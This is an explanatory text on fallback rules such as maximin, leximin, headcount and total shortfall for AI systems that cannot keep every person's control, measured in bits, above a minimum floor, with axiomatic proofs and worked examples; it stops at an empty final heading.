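# Leximin and maximin fallbacks when an AI cannot keep everyone's control above a minimum

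## Control floors, why they can conflict, and the fallback rules

Maximin and leximin are rules for choosing between options that affect several people. Both rank the options first by how the worst-off person fares. Economists and philosophers know them mainly from debates about income and welfare, where maximin goes back to John Rawls. The rules also apply to an AI system that works among several people, such as a robot on a hospital ward or an assistant that a family shares. Such a system changes how much each person can decide for themselves, so its designer may require it to leave everyone at least a minimum of control, called a control floor. Sometimes no available plan does this for everyone, and the system needs a fallback rule, such as maximin or leximin, to choose among the plans it has.

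### Measuring control

A control floor is a minimum on a measure of how much a person can affect what happens, usually expressed in bits. Someone with n bits of control can reliably choose between 2^n outcomes, so 1 bit corresponds to two outcomes and 3 bits to eight. At 0 bits, nothing the person does makes a difference. The number of bits can also be fractional, because people often have only partial influence over an outcome.

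The best-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. Suppose a person picks actions at random, and an observer sees only the state of the world afterwards. The observer learns something about which action the person took, and information theory expresses that amount in bits, as the mutual information between action and state. Empowerment is the largest amount that any way of picking the actions could produce:

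empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S the later state and p(a) the probability of each action. If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. In a maze where an agent can step in four directions or stand still, an agent on an open square can reach five squares in one step, or about 2.3 bits. At a dead end it can reach two, or 1 bit. The agent must also be able to perceive the result, so a switch for a lamp that nobody sees adds nothing.

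Empowerment is defined without reference to what anyone might want. The main alternative counts the goals a person can reach. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take a wide family of goals a person might have and estimate the probability that the person would reach each one if they tried, discounted for delay. They raise each of these values to a power greater than one, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. A person who can choose any one of k goals and be sure of reaching it has log₂ k bits, so the measure uses the same scale as empowerment.

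Goal counting and empowerment can still give different values. Suppose a person can choose which of two fair coins to toss, and each of the four possible results is a different goal. With an exponent of 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so goal counting gives the person 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the result always shows which coin the person tossed. Goal counting has its own drawback, because it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and errors in either affect the result.

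### Why a floor rather than a maximum

Much of the work on assistance through empowerment has tried to increase a measure of a person's control. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control their environment instead of guessing the person's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models by training the assistant to fill in predictable text, such as boilerplate code, and leave the important design decisions to the human.

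Maximizing an imperfect measure is risky. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a small example of how it can go badly wrong. A person has one of four goals and three time steps to reach it. Under one robot policy, seven switches respond to the person, but every route to a goal stays shut. The person has eight distinguishable moves at each step, which gives 3 bits of empowerment per step and 9 bits in all. Under the other policy, the switches freeze and the routes open. The person can then reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives thirteen distinguishable histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment chooses the first policy, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

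With a floor of 3 bits of empowerment, both policies in this example pass, including the useless one. The floor therefore does not fix the measure, but it does remove the pressure towards the useless policy, because the robot can now choose between the two on other grounds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment or goal counting is a safe objective on its own, and Heitzig and Potham have their robot maximize only softly because they expect their metric to miss some aspects of power.

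A second reason for setting a floor for each person is that total control can rise while one person's share vanishes. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows in simulations that an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. A floor for each person is a guarantee that a designer can state and an auditor can check one person at a time. It also leaves the system free to do its job as long as everyone stays above the minimum.

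Limited evidence suggests that people value such a promise. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) had pairs of strangers play Tetris online while an algorithm decided who would steer the next seven pieces. The algorithm guaranteed each player at least 25, 33 or 50 percent of the turns. Among the weaker players, those with the 33 percent guarantee trusted the system significantly more than those with 25 percent, and the teams' median scores rose with the guarantee. Turns at the controls are closer to human control than money is, but the game had low stakes, and the study measured control as a share of turns rather than in bits.

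How high to set a floor is a separate and mostly open question. In welfare economics and philosophy, the view that everyone should have enough is called sufficientarianism. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) observes that applying this view requires a specific threshold, and that almost nothing has been written about how to choose one. It cites Timmer's 2022 proposal to leave the choice to fair democratic procedures. Nobody has shown that 3 bits, or any other figure, is the right minimum for a person.

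### When no plan meets every floor

Write cᵢ(p) for the control that plan p leaves to person i, and fᵢ for that person's floor. The floors are jointly unsatisfiable when the set

{ p : cᵢ(p) ≥ fᵢ for every person i }

is empty, although for each person taken alone some plan meets the floor. The second half of the definition matters. If no plan could give a person their minimum even with everyone else out of the picture, the floor is simply out of reach for that person, and there is no conflict between people to resolve.

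Conflicts arise easily around a shared bottleneck. Suppose a ward has two patients in wheelchairs and one corridor, where a robot must keep a bulky supply trolley. The trolley fits only outside the first patient's door or outside the second's. A patient with a clear door can get to eight places, which is 3 bits of control. A patient with the trolley outside can get to only the bed and the bathroom, which is 1 bit. Putting the trolley outside the first door gives (1, 3), and putting it outside the second gives (3, 1). If the floor is 3 bits each, each position meets the floor for one patient, but neither meets it for both. Yang and colleagues had expected bottlenecks of this kind, where an assistant can affect a limited resource, to be the main setting in which helping one person harms another.

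The robot could take turns between the patients. If it moves the trolley every hour, each patient averages 2 bits, which would satisfy a floor of 2 but not of 3. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) work out the limits of such sharing. A decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several actions, each action gives every person some reward, and each person is guaranteed a fixed fraction of the best they could get. Their simplest conflict has two people and two actions, with each action benefiting a different person. If both people are guaranteed more than half of their best, no mixture of the two actions can honour both guarantees.

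They also prove that some mixture will succeed if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the guaranteed fractions add up to no more than 1, since the decision-maker can then pick each person's favourite action in proportion to that person's fraction. The second is that no fraction exceeds 1/k, where k is the number of people or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. So three people can each have at least a third of the most they could have, however much their interests conflict.

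These results concern average rewards, so they apply to control only if a floor on average control is good enough, which it often isn't. For example, a patient who has 3 bits of control for six hours and 0 bits for the next four averages 1.8 bits, but still has no control for four hours. Taking turns does not help meet a floor that must hold at every moment.

Floors can also leave a system no room to use its own judgement. In one version of Claure and colleagues' algorithm, K people each have a guaranteed rate v, and the robot follows its own judgement only with probability 1 − Kv. If two people each have a guaranteed rate of 50 percent, that probability is zero. If three people each have a guaranteed rate above one third, the expression is negative, so the guarantees cannot all hold.

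Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could treat their power metric as a constraint while it optimizes something else, for instance by never letting long-term human power fall below its starting level. They add in parentheses that this might make the problem infeasible, then study a robot that pursues the metric itself. The constraint they mention applies to everyone's combined power. Setting a separate floor for each person can fail in another way, because people may need incompatible things from the same plan.

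### Four fallback rules

Once the floors are jointly unsatisfiable, something has to give, and there are several reasonable ways to decide what.

- Maximin: choose a plan whose worst-off person has as much control as possible.
- Leximin: do the same, but break ties by the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.
- Headcount rule: choose the plan that leaves the most people at or above their floors.
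- Total-shortfall rule: choose the plan with the smallest sum of the amounts by which people fall below their floors.

The headcount and total-shortfall rules come from the sufficientarian literature. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) presents counting the people who reach a threshold as the natural way to express sufficientarianism numerically. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* separates such "sufficiency-count" rankings from "sufficiency-gap" rankings, which measure how far people fall short. Manupriya and colleagues also sum shortfalls, to score an algorithm while it is still learning. They assume that some plan honours every guarantee, so they use the sum to measure error, not to choose a plan when none honours them all.

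An example with three people shows how far apart the rules can be. Each person has a floor of 3 bits.

| Plan | Control of persons 1, 2 and 3 (bits) | Lowest control | People at or above the floor | Total shortfall (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2, 2.5, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.9, 6, 6 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.1 |

Maximin rejects C and leaves a tie between A and B, since the worst-off person has 2 bits in both. But B is a Pareto improvement on A, because persons 2 and 3 gain and person 1 loses nothing. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point with two people and two actions. One person gets a reward of 1 from either action, and the other gets 1 from the first and 2 from the second, so a rule based only on the minimum reward cannot distinguish the two actions.

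Leximin can choose between A and B. It sorts each plan's figures from lowest to highest and compares the lists at the first place where they differ. A and B first differ at the second place, where B has 2.5 bits and A has 2, so leximin ranks B higher. Plan C loses to both at the first place by a tenth of a bit, the difference between 4 outcomes and about 3.7, and its later figures can't change that. Compared with B, C would have raised person 2 from fewer than 6 outcomes to 64 and person 3 from 16 to 64. If C had left person 1 with exactly 2 bits, leximin would have picked it.

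The headcount and total-shortfall rules both pick C, which brings two people up to their floors and leaves the third 1.1 bits short. Neither rule counts control above the floor, so (1.9, 3, 3) would rank level with C under both. Both rules can also rate a plan well when it leaves someone with no control. Under (0, 3, 3), person 1 can affect nothing, but the headcount rule ranks the plan level with C and above B. The total-shortfall rule ranks it level with A, because one person who is 3 bits short adds up to the same total as three people who are 1 bit short each. A designer who uses these rules to avoid the harshness of leximin therefore risks abandoning one person completely.

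None of the three plans in the example gives person 1 the full 3 bits, so on the strict definition there should be another plan that does, for instance one where the robot attends only to person 1 and the result is (3, 0, 0). All four rules reject that plan, and adding it changes none of the choices above. The designer also has a choice that the example doesn't show because its floors are equal. As defined here, maximin and leximin compare people's control, and the floors only determine when these rules apply. A designer could instead apply them to shortfalls, giving priority to whoever is furthest below their own floor. If one person has 4 bits against a floor of 5, and another has 2.5 bits against a floor of 3, comparing shortfalls protects the first person, while comparing control protects the second.

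No published study has yet tested leximin as a fallback for floors on human control. The learning experiment in Heitzig and Potham's (2025) *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* has only one human, so conflicts between people cannot occur. Yang and colleagues simulated two people, but the joint objective they tried adds up their empowerment and gives no priority to the person with less. In their review of earlier work on assisting several people at once, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list methods that combine people's empowerment or aggregate their utilities, but no test of leximin.

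Most of what is known about these rules therefore comes from welfare economics, fair division and reinforcement learning. It consists of formal proofs, worked calculations, thought experiments, simulations, field data from classrooms and citizens' assemblies, and studies of the choices people make. A proof also applies to control if its assumptions hold when control is measured in bits. Results about money, rewards or school places need further argument before they can be applied to control, because a person who would accept a smaller share of those may not accept less say over their own situation.

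## Formal proofs: what the axioms say about maximin and leximin

Welfare economists usually study rules such as maximin and leximin by listing axioms, which are conditions that a good ranking should meet, and working out which rules meet them. Sometimes only one rule does, and a proof of this is called a characterization of the rule. Designers can use a characterization to test their judgement, because anyone who finds the rule too harsh has to give up at least one of the axioms.

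The proofs are about welfare, but they only require a number for each person, so they also apply to bits of control. They assume that these numbers are all that matters about a plan. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, justifies this restriction mainly on practical grounds, since nearly all the results in the field depend on it. When the numbers measure control, the restriction leaves out what limits each person's control. A patient whose door is blocked by a trolley and a patient whose door the robot has locked may both have 1 bit, and the axioms treat them alike.

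### The axioms

Let x and y be plans that leave person i with xᵢ and yᵢ bits of control. We write x ≽ y when x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y when x is better than y, and x ~ y when they are equally good.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount. | If y is a reordering of x, then x ~ y. |
| Weak Pareto | A plan that gives everyone more is better. | If xᵢ > yᵢ for every i, then x ≻ y. |
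| Strong Pareto | A plan that gives someone more and nobody less is better. | If xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for some j, then x ≻ y. |
| Separability | Unaffected people do not matter. | If xᵢ = yᵢ for everyone in a group, changing those shared values does not change how x and y rank. |
| Hammond equity | When two people are in conflict, the one who is worse off either way gets priority. | If yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ, and xₖ = yₖ for everyone else, then x ≽ y. |
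| Continuity | Rankings do not jump. | If plans x¹, x², … approach x and each is ≽ y, then x ≽ y (and the same with ≽ reversed). |

Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, is the demanding axiom because it applies regardless of the size of the gain and the loss. It ranks (1.1, 1.2) at least as high as (1, 10), although the first person gains 0.1 bits and the second drops from 10 bits to 1.2, or from 1,024 outcomes to about 2.3. It also does not always reduce inequality. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, compare the utilities (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). Hammond equity ranks the first list at least as high as the second, although the first is more unequal by several standard measures, including the Gini index.

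Anonymity is more open to objection when applied to control than to income. The economist Amartya Sen warns in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that objections to it are especially serious where personal liberty is at stake. If a resident and a visitor swap their amounts of control over what happens in the resident's home, anonymity implies that the situations before and after the swap are equally good.

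### How the axioms lead to leximin

Sen defined leximin in 1970, and Hammond proved in 1976 that it is the only transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as z and z is at least as good as y, x is at least as good as y.

The proof for two people is short. Suppose plan x gives (2, 3) and plan y gives (1, 6). Leximin prefers x because its lowest figure is higher. The same ranking follows from the axioms if we add a third plan z that gives (1.5, 1.8). By Hammond equity, z is at least as good as y, because the worse-off person gains and remains the worse off. By strong Pareto, x is better than z, because both people have more. By transitivity, x is therefore better than y. If the lowest figures are equal, the plan with the higher other figure is better by strong Pareto, and if both figures are equal,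 the plans tie by anonymity.

The same argument works for three people, but the result is harder to accept. Suppose y gives (1, 6, 6) and x gives (2, 2.5, 2.5).

1. Raise person 1 to 1.3 and lower person 2 to 1.8. By Hammond equity, (1.3, 1.8, 6) is at least as good as y.
2. Raise person 1 to 1.5 and lower person 3 to 1.9. By Hammond equity again, (1.5, 1.8, 1.9) is at least as good as the previous list.
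3. Everyone has more under x than in this last list, so x is better than y.

Each step involves a conflict between only two people, but together the steps let person 1 override both of the others. The proof for a larger group only needs more steps, at most one for each person who is not the worst off.

Sen considers this the least acceptable part of leximin. Giving priority to the worse off of two people may seem reasonable, but Sen asks whether it makes sense in a community of a billion when everyone else's interests conflict with that person's. Sen traces the problem to separability. Hammond equity applies to two people in a group of any size, provided the others are unaffected, and Sen proves that a version limited to two-person groups has the same extreme result once separability is added. A designer who accepts the two-person judgement can therefore reject leximin for a ward of thirty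 patients, but must then let the number of people affected, or the amounts they have, influence the choice.

### Ties at the bottom

Maximin satisfies weak Pareto, because the lowest figure must rise if everyone's figure does. It fails strong Pareto, as its tie between plans A and B in the three-plan example shows. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto, because if nobody loses and somebody gains, no figure in the sorted list falls and at least one rises. The improved plan therefore has the higher figure at the first position where the lists differ, so leximin ranks it higher.

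Maximin also fails separability, which could matter more often. For example, one patient might have a floor of 1 bit and have exactly 1 bit whatever the robot does, while the other patients have higher floors that cannot all be met. If every plan leaves each of the others with at least 1 bit, the lowest figure is always 1, so maximin ranks all the plans equally and gives no guidance on how to treat the other patients. Leximin ignores the unaffected patient and compares the plans by the others' figures.

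Bosmans and Ooghe show that the choice between continuity and separability is close to the whole difference between maximin and leximin. They start from anonymity, weak Pareto and a milder form of Hammond equity, which applies only when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off. Adding continuity leaves maximin as the only possible rule, while adding separability instead leaves only leximin.

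### Leximin can jump

Leximin fails continuity. For every positive whole number n, leximin ranks the plan (2 + 1/n, 2.5, 2.5) above the plan (2, 6, 6), because the lowest figure in the first plan is above 2. As n grows, the first plan approaches (2, 2.5, 2.5), which leximin ranks below (2, 6, 6) because the lowest figures tie at 2 and the second-lowest figures decide the ranking. A difference of a billionth of a bit for person 1 can therefore decide whether persons 2 and 3 have 6 bits each or 2.5.

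No rule that always prefers the list with the higher minimum can be continuous and also satisfy strong Pareto. Adding any small positive amount to every figure in (2, 2, 2) raises its minimum above 2, so the new list beats (2, 2.5, 4). By continuity, (2, 2, 2) itself must be at least as good as (2, 2.5, 4), but strong Pareto ranks it as worse.

The jump matters in practice because a robot has to estimate control. Suppose two plans truly give (2, 2.5, 2.5) and (2, 6, 6), and the robot estimates person 1's control separately for each, with small random errors. The two estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so leximin will almost never compare the second figures. If the errors are equally likely to favour either plan, the robot will choose the first plan half the time, although the second is a Pareto improvement. Leximin therefore loses most of its advantage over maximin when estimates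 are noisy, unless the robot can tell that both plans affect person 1 in the same way and so uses a single estimate for both.

The worst-off person keeps some protection, but estimation errors harm the other people. If every estimate is within e bits of the truth, the lowest figure in the chosen plan is at most 2e bits below the highest minimum any plan could have achieved.

One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences under 0.1 bits count as ties, and plans A, B and C give (2.00, 6), (2.08, 5) and (2.16, 4). A beats B and B beats C, because their lowest figures tie and their second figures decide. But C beats A, because their lowest figures differ by 0.16 bits. Rounding all the estimates to fixed steps before comparing them avoids the circle, though a small difference can still decide the ranking if two estimates, such as 2.04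 and 2.06, round to different steps.

### What leximin needs to know

Leximin depends only on who is worse off than whom, within and across plans, not on the size of the differences. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, express this as a condition that the ranking must not change when we apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. Converting bits into outcomes applies such a function, so leximin gives the same ranking on both scales.

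The total-shortfall rule can rank plans differently depending on whether control is measured in bits or in outcomes. If each person's floor is 3 bits, the plans (2, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 3) tie, because each has a total shortfall of 3 bits. Measured in outcomes, the floor is 8, the first plan becomes (4, 4, 4) with a shortfall of 12, and the second becomes (1, 8, 8) with a shortfall of 7. The rule then ranks the second plan higher, even though it leaves one person with no control.

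d'Aspremont and Gevers also show how far this limit on information goes towards justifying leximin. Suppose one person is worse off than another under both plans, and the two want different plans. If only the order of the four numbers counts, every such conflict looks the same, so a rule has to settle them all in the same way. Given anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the condition that other available plans make no difference, it must either always favour the worse off or always favour the better off. Excluding the rule that puts the best-off person first leaves leximin. If the ranking may instead use gains and losses but not levels, anonymity, strong Pareto and the same independence condition lead to simply adding up everyone's numbers.

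This argument for leximin is weaker when control is measured in bits, because bits allow both kinds of comparison. A designer can see that one patient gains 0.1 bits while another loses 3.5, and Sen finds priority for the worse off much more persuasive when such differences have no meaning. However, an extra bit always doubles the number of outcomes, and nobody has shown that going from two outcomes to four matters as much to a person as going from 32 to 64. Distrust of such comparisons is a reason to use leximin, but a designer who trusts them has to justify choosing a rule that doesn't use them.

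### Tiny gains against large losses

Fleurbaey and Tungodden showed in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that it is hard to find a compromise that puts the worst off first without letting a trivial gain for them outweigh everything else. Under their conditions, a rule must either let tiny gains to enough well-off people outweigh a large loss to the worst-off person, or let a tiny gain to that person outweigh large losses to any number of others.

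*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2025) gives a proof that relies mainly on replication invariance. This condition requires that if plan x is at least as good as plan y for some group, the same holds when the group and both plans are copied any number of times. The proof also uses weak Pareto and the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not make a plan worse.

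Take ten people, one with 1 bit and nine with 6 bits, and suppose a rule makes two modest judgements:

- Lowering the one person to 0.9 bits is acceptable if the other nine rise to 8.
- Giving a badly-off person 1 extra bit is worth a loss of 0.25 bits for each of the best off, however many there are.

If we copy the group 100 times, replication invariance and the first judgement imply that 100 people with 0.9 bits and 900 with 8 is at least as good as 100 with 1 bit and 900 with 6. Under the second judgement, we can then give one of the badly-off people 1 bit by taking 0.25 bits from each of the 900. Sharing that bit equally among all 100 badly-off people gives each of them 0.01 bits. After nine rounds, 100 people have 0.99 bits and 900 have 5.75. Every step was acceptable, so this should be at least as good as 100 people with 1 bit and 900 with 6. But everyone has less, so the two judgements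 cannot both hold.

*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, derives the same conflict without the sharing step, using a stronger version of the second judgement. In their classification, leximin keeps the priority for the worst off and gives up the first kind of judgement. Adding up everyone's benefits keeps the first kind of judgement and gives up the priority, even if the worse off get any finite extra weight.

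Sakamoto derives leximin using a principle that sounds much milder than Hammond equity. For every gain to a worse-off person, the principle requires that some loss be small enough for the gain to outweigh it, no matter how many better-off people bear that loss. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this principle together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance.

Switching to the total-shortfall rule does not avoid the dilemma either. With floors of 3 bits, moving from (1.9, 6, 6) to (1.91, 3, 3) reduces the total shortfall from 1.1 to 1.09 bits, so the rule favors taking 3 bits from each of two people to give a third person 0.01 bits. It limits the damage only by counting any drop below a floor as added shortfall.

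One solution is to drop replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule called geometric Gini, which sorts people by how well off they are and adds up their figures, weighted 1 for the best off, 2 for the next, then 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight is finite but always exceeds the combined weights of all the others. For the three plans in the earlier example, the totals are 14 for A, 17 for B and 25.6 for C, so the rule picks C despite the loss of a tenth of a bit. Unlike any of the four fallback rules, it both picks C and ranks (0, 3, 3), with a total of 9, below all three plans.

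The drawback is that the ranking depends on the size of the group. Geometric Gini ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. This may be tolerable for a robot that serves one household of fixed size. It is more awkward for a system that runs in many households, because its choice for two identical homes could change if it evaluated them together.

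Sakamoto's own compromise also drops replication invariance, and it resembles a fallback for floors. It combines the average level with a penalty for the total shortfall below a threshold, and the balance between them depends on the number of people. Like the total-shortfall rule, it ranks (2, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 3) equally when the threshold is 3, because both plans have the same average and shortfall. Sakamoto acknowledges that the rule can allow a great sacrifice by one person for large gains to everyone else, and suggests variants that make one of the two terms nonlinear.

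### The Nash product

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan apply the axiomatic method to an agent that learns a policy affecting several people. Each person has their own reward function, and a rule ranks policies by the total reward each person can expect over an episode. Mandal and Gan propose four axioms for this rule, which are strong Pareto, anonymity, a form of continuity and a condition on ratios. The ratio condition applies to two pairs of policies. If, for each person, the ratio of their expected reward under the first policy to that under the second is the same in both pairs, the rule must rank both pairs the same way.

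They prove that, with at least four actions in each state, the Nash product is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, apart from rescalings that leave its ranking unchanged. The Nash product multiplies everyone's totals together.

Ranking policies by the minimum fails two of the axioms. One is strong Pareto, as the example with two people and two actions showed. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto because it breaks ties in the minimum by comparing the second-lowest figures.

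The objection about ratios also applies to leximin. In Mandal and Gan's example, one policy gives two people (0.5, 0.5) per step and another gives (0.75, 0.375), so the first has the higher minimum. If the second person's rewards are all multiplied by four, the policies give (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and the second has the higher minimum, although each person's ratio between the policies is unchanged. The minimums are not tied in either comparison, so the policy that leximin selects also changes.

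Leximin also fails their continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of a better and a worse policy to be exactly as good as any policy ranked between them. Leximin ranks (2, 5) below (3, 3) and above (1, 1), but every mixture of (3, 3) and (1, 1) gives both people the same amount. A mixture is worse than (2, 5) if it gives each person 2 or less and better if it gives each person more than 2, so no mixture is exactly as good.

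Whether these failures count against leximin depends on what information the control measure provides. The Nash product requires a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios, which leximin does not. But the product does not require a common unit, because doubling one person's figures in every plan leaves its ranking unchanged, whereas an error in one person's scale can change leximin's ranking.

Bits have a natural zero, but their ratios are a problem. Going from 1 bit to 2 and from 3 bits to 6 are both doublings, though the first adds two outcomes and the second adds 56. Whether the Nash product protects the worst off therefore depends on whether a designer multiplies bits or outcomes. Multiplying outcomes ranks options by the sum of everyone's bits, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. This ranks (0, 6, 6) above (3.9, 3.9, 3.9), since 12 bits is more than 11.7, and leaves one person with no control. Multiplying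 bits gives (0, 6, 6) a score of zero, so the equal split wins.

If someone has 0 bits under every plan, every product is zero, so the product rule cannot rank the plans, even when one is a Pareto improvement on another. Mandal and Gan's uniqueness proof uses strictly positive values, so this cannot happen there.

When all values are positive, maximizing the Nash product limits how much the worst off can lose. Mandal and Gan prove that each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, and that no better guarantee is possible. For example, suppose one action gives two people (1, 1) and another gives (0.1, 10). Maximin and leximin always choose the first action. The Nash product is highest when the agent uses each action half the time, for an average of (0.55, 5.5). Compared with maximin, the first person loses almost half, and the second gets more than five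 times as much.

As with taking turns, such an average does not help with a floor that must hold at every moment. A more basic obstacle to applying these results to control is that Mandal and Gan assume each state and action gives a person a fixed reward, so that a policy's value is a sum of rewards. How much a person can affect from a given state usually depends on what the robot will do next, so control changes with the policy being ranked. The comparisons between finished lists of numbers still hold, but the uniqueness result and the 1/n guarantee would need new proofs.

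## Formal proofs: an AI objective that gives extra weight to the least powerful

The axioms in the previous section were written for welfare. Heitzig and Potham use the same method to derive an objective for control. It gives every plan a single score in which people with little control count for more, and a parameter, ξ, sets how much more. Because their axioms are about human power measured in bits, the results apply to control without being converted from money or welfare, but they rely on their goal-counting measure.

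### From goals to one score

The objective starts from the discounted probability that a person could reach each possible goal, which Heitzig and Potham call the person's capability C for that goal. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world has ended without it. Otherwise

C now = γ × (expected C after the next step)

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts for delay. The goal-counting measure then turns a person's capabilities into their individual power, in bits:

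I = log₂ of the sum over goals of C^ζ

An exponent ζ above 1 makes reliable goals count for more relative to unreliable ones. Suppose ζ is 2, γ is 0.9 and a patient has three possible goals. The patient is already in their room (C = 1), can certainly reach the garden in one step (C = 0.9), and has one attempt at reaching the canteen, with a 50% chance of success (C = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45). The squares of these values add up to about 2.01, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 1, so the patient has about 1 bit.

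The last step combines everyone's individual power into present aggregate power:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

A person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, and a person with more control adds less. The sum measures disempowerment, so P is high when the sum is small. With ξ = 1, if one patient has 3 bits and another has 1 bit, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 and P is about 0.68. If each has 2 bits, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 0.5 and P is 1. A small gain for someone with 1 bit counts 4 times as much as the same gain for someone with 3 bits if ξ is 1, and 64 times as much if ξ is 3.

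The full objective then combines P over time and over uncertain futures, with a separate parameter for each. Trade-offs between people at any one moment depend only on P.

### The axioms behind the formula

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose this formula because it had properties they wanted. The August 2026 version proves that it is the only formula that satisfies a list of axioms. Several familiar axioms require P to depend only on people's individual power, satisfy anonymity and separability, be continuous, and rise whenever anyone gains power. These imply that P is an increasing function of a sum in which each person contributes an amount f(I) that depends only on their own power.

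Four more axioms narrow down f:

- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power to the group does not change P.
- Delay invariance: discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor does not change how situations rank.
- Inequality aversion: a Pigou-Dalton transfer of bits to a less powerful person raises P.
- Limited trade-off: if two people are equally powerful, some losses to one are too large for any gain to the other to make up.

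Multiplying every capability by a discount factor of 0.9 lowers everyone's power by the same amount, about 0.3 bits when ζ is 2. Delay invariance therefore requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. Only three kinds of function allow this: a straight line, an exponential that grows ever faster, and an exponential that levels off, f(I) = −2^(−ξI).

Heitzig and Potham then use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to select the f that levels off. Inequality aversion requires each extra bit to add less than the one before, and limited trade-off requires a ceiling on what one person can contribute. Disempowerment focus is enough to make this selection without either axiom. If f had no ceiling, adding an ever more powerful person would keep raising the sum, so P could not stay the same. Disempowerment focus and delay invariance, together with the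 familiar axioms, therefore imply both inequality aversion and limited trade-off. A final axiom, about one person in two independent situations, leads to the logarithm in P, which does not affect the ranking.

Delay invariance is also the axiom that a supporter of control floors has most reason to reject, because it doesn't allow a threshold to affect the ranking. If two people each have a floor of 3 bits, the total-shortfall rule ranks (2.9, 3.1) above (2.8, 9), because the total shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2 bits. If both people lose 1 bit, the plans become (1.9, 2.1) and (1.8, 8), with total shortfalls of 2 and 1.2 bits, and the ranking reverses. Someone who thinks that falling below 3 bits matters in a special way will not object to this reversal.

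### What ξ protects

The main corollary for individuals is that if k + 1 people have 1 bit each and k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k of them can make up for the other person losing their bit. Before the loss, the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes 1, and the others contribute something positive however much they gain. The sum has therefore risen, so P has fallen.

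| ξ | Largest number of others whose gains can never outweigh one person's last bit | Smallest loss that no gain to one equally powerful person can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 bits |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 0.03 bits |

To protect one person's last bit against everyone else in a world of eight billion, 2^ξ must be at least eight billion, so ξ must be at least about 33.

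If there is just one more person than the corollary allows, the robot may take one person's last bit to raise each of the others from 1 bit to anything above 2. At ξ = 3, for example, it may not take that bit to benefit seven others, but it may do so to raise eight others from 1 bit to 2.1 bits each.

The last column of the table comes from a more general version of the same calculation. If k + 1 people have equal power, no gain to the others can make up for a loss of log₂(k + 1)/ξ bits to one of them, whatever level they start from. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can justify taking the other's only bit. If they have 10 bits each, no gain to one can justify reducing the other to 9, even though 9 bits still leaves 512 outcomes.

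This makes ξ hard to set for groups of different sizes. A value of 33 stops eight billion people from overriding one. But in a household of two people with 1 bit each, it also prevents reducing one person from 2 outcomes to 1.95, even if the other would gain unlimited control.

The 2025 paper set ξ to 1, a much milder setting. At that value, the objective divides 1 by each person's number of outcomes, adds up the results, and ranks plans by the total. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, when people have many options, taking one option from a person is acceptable if someone with the same number of options gains two, or if someone with twice as many options gains five.

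### From adding up bits to leximin

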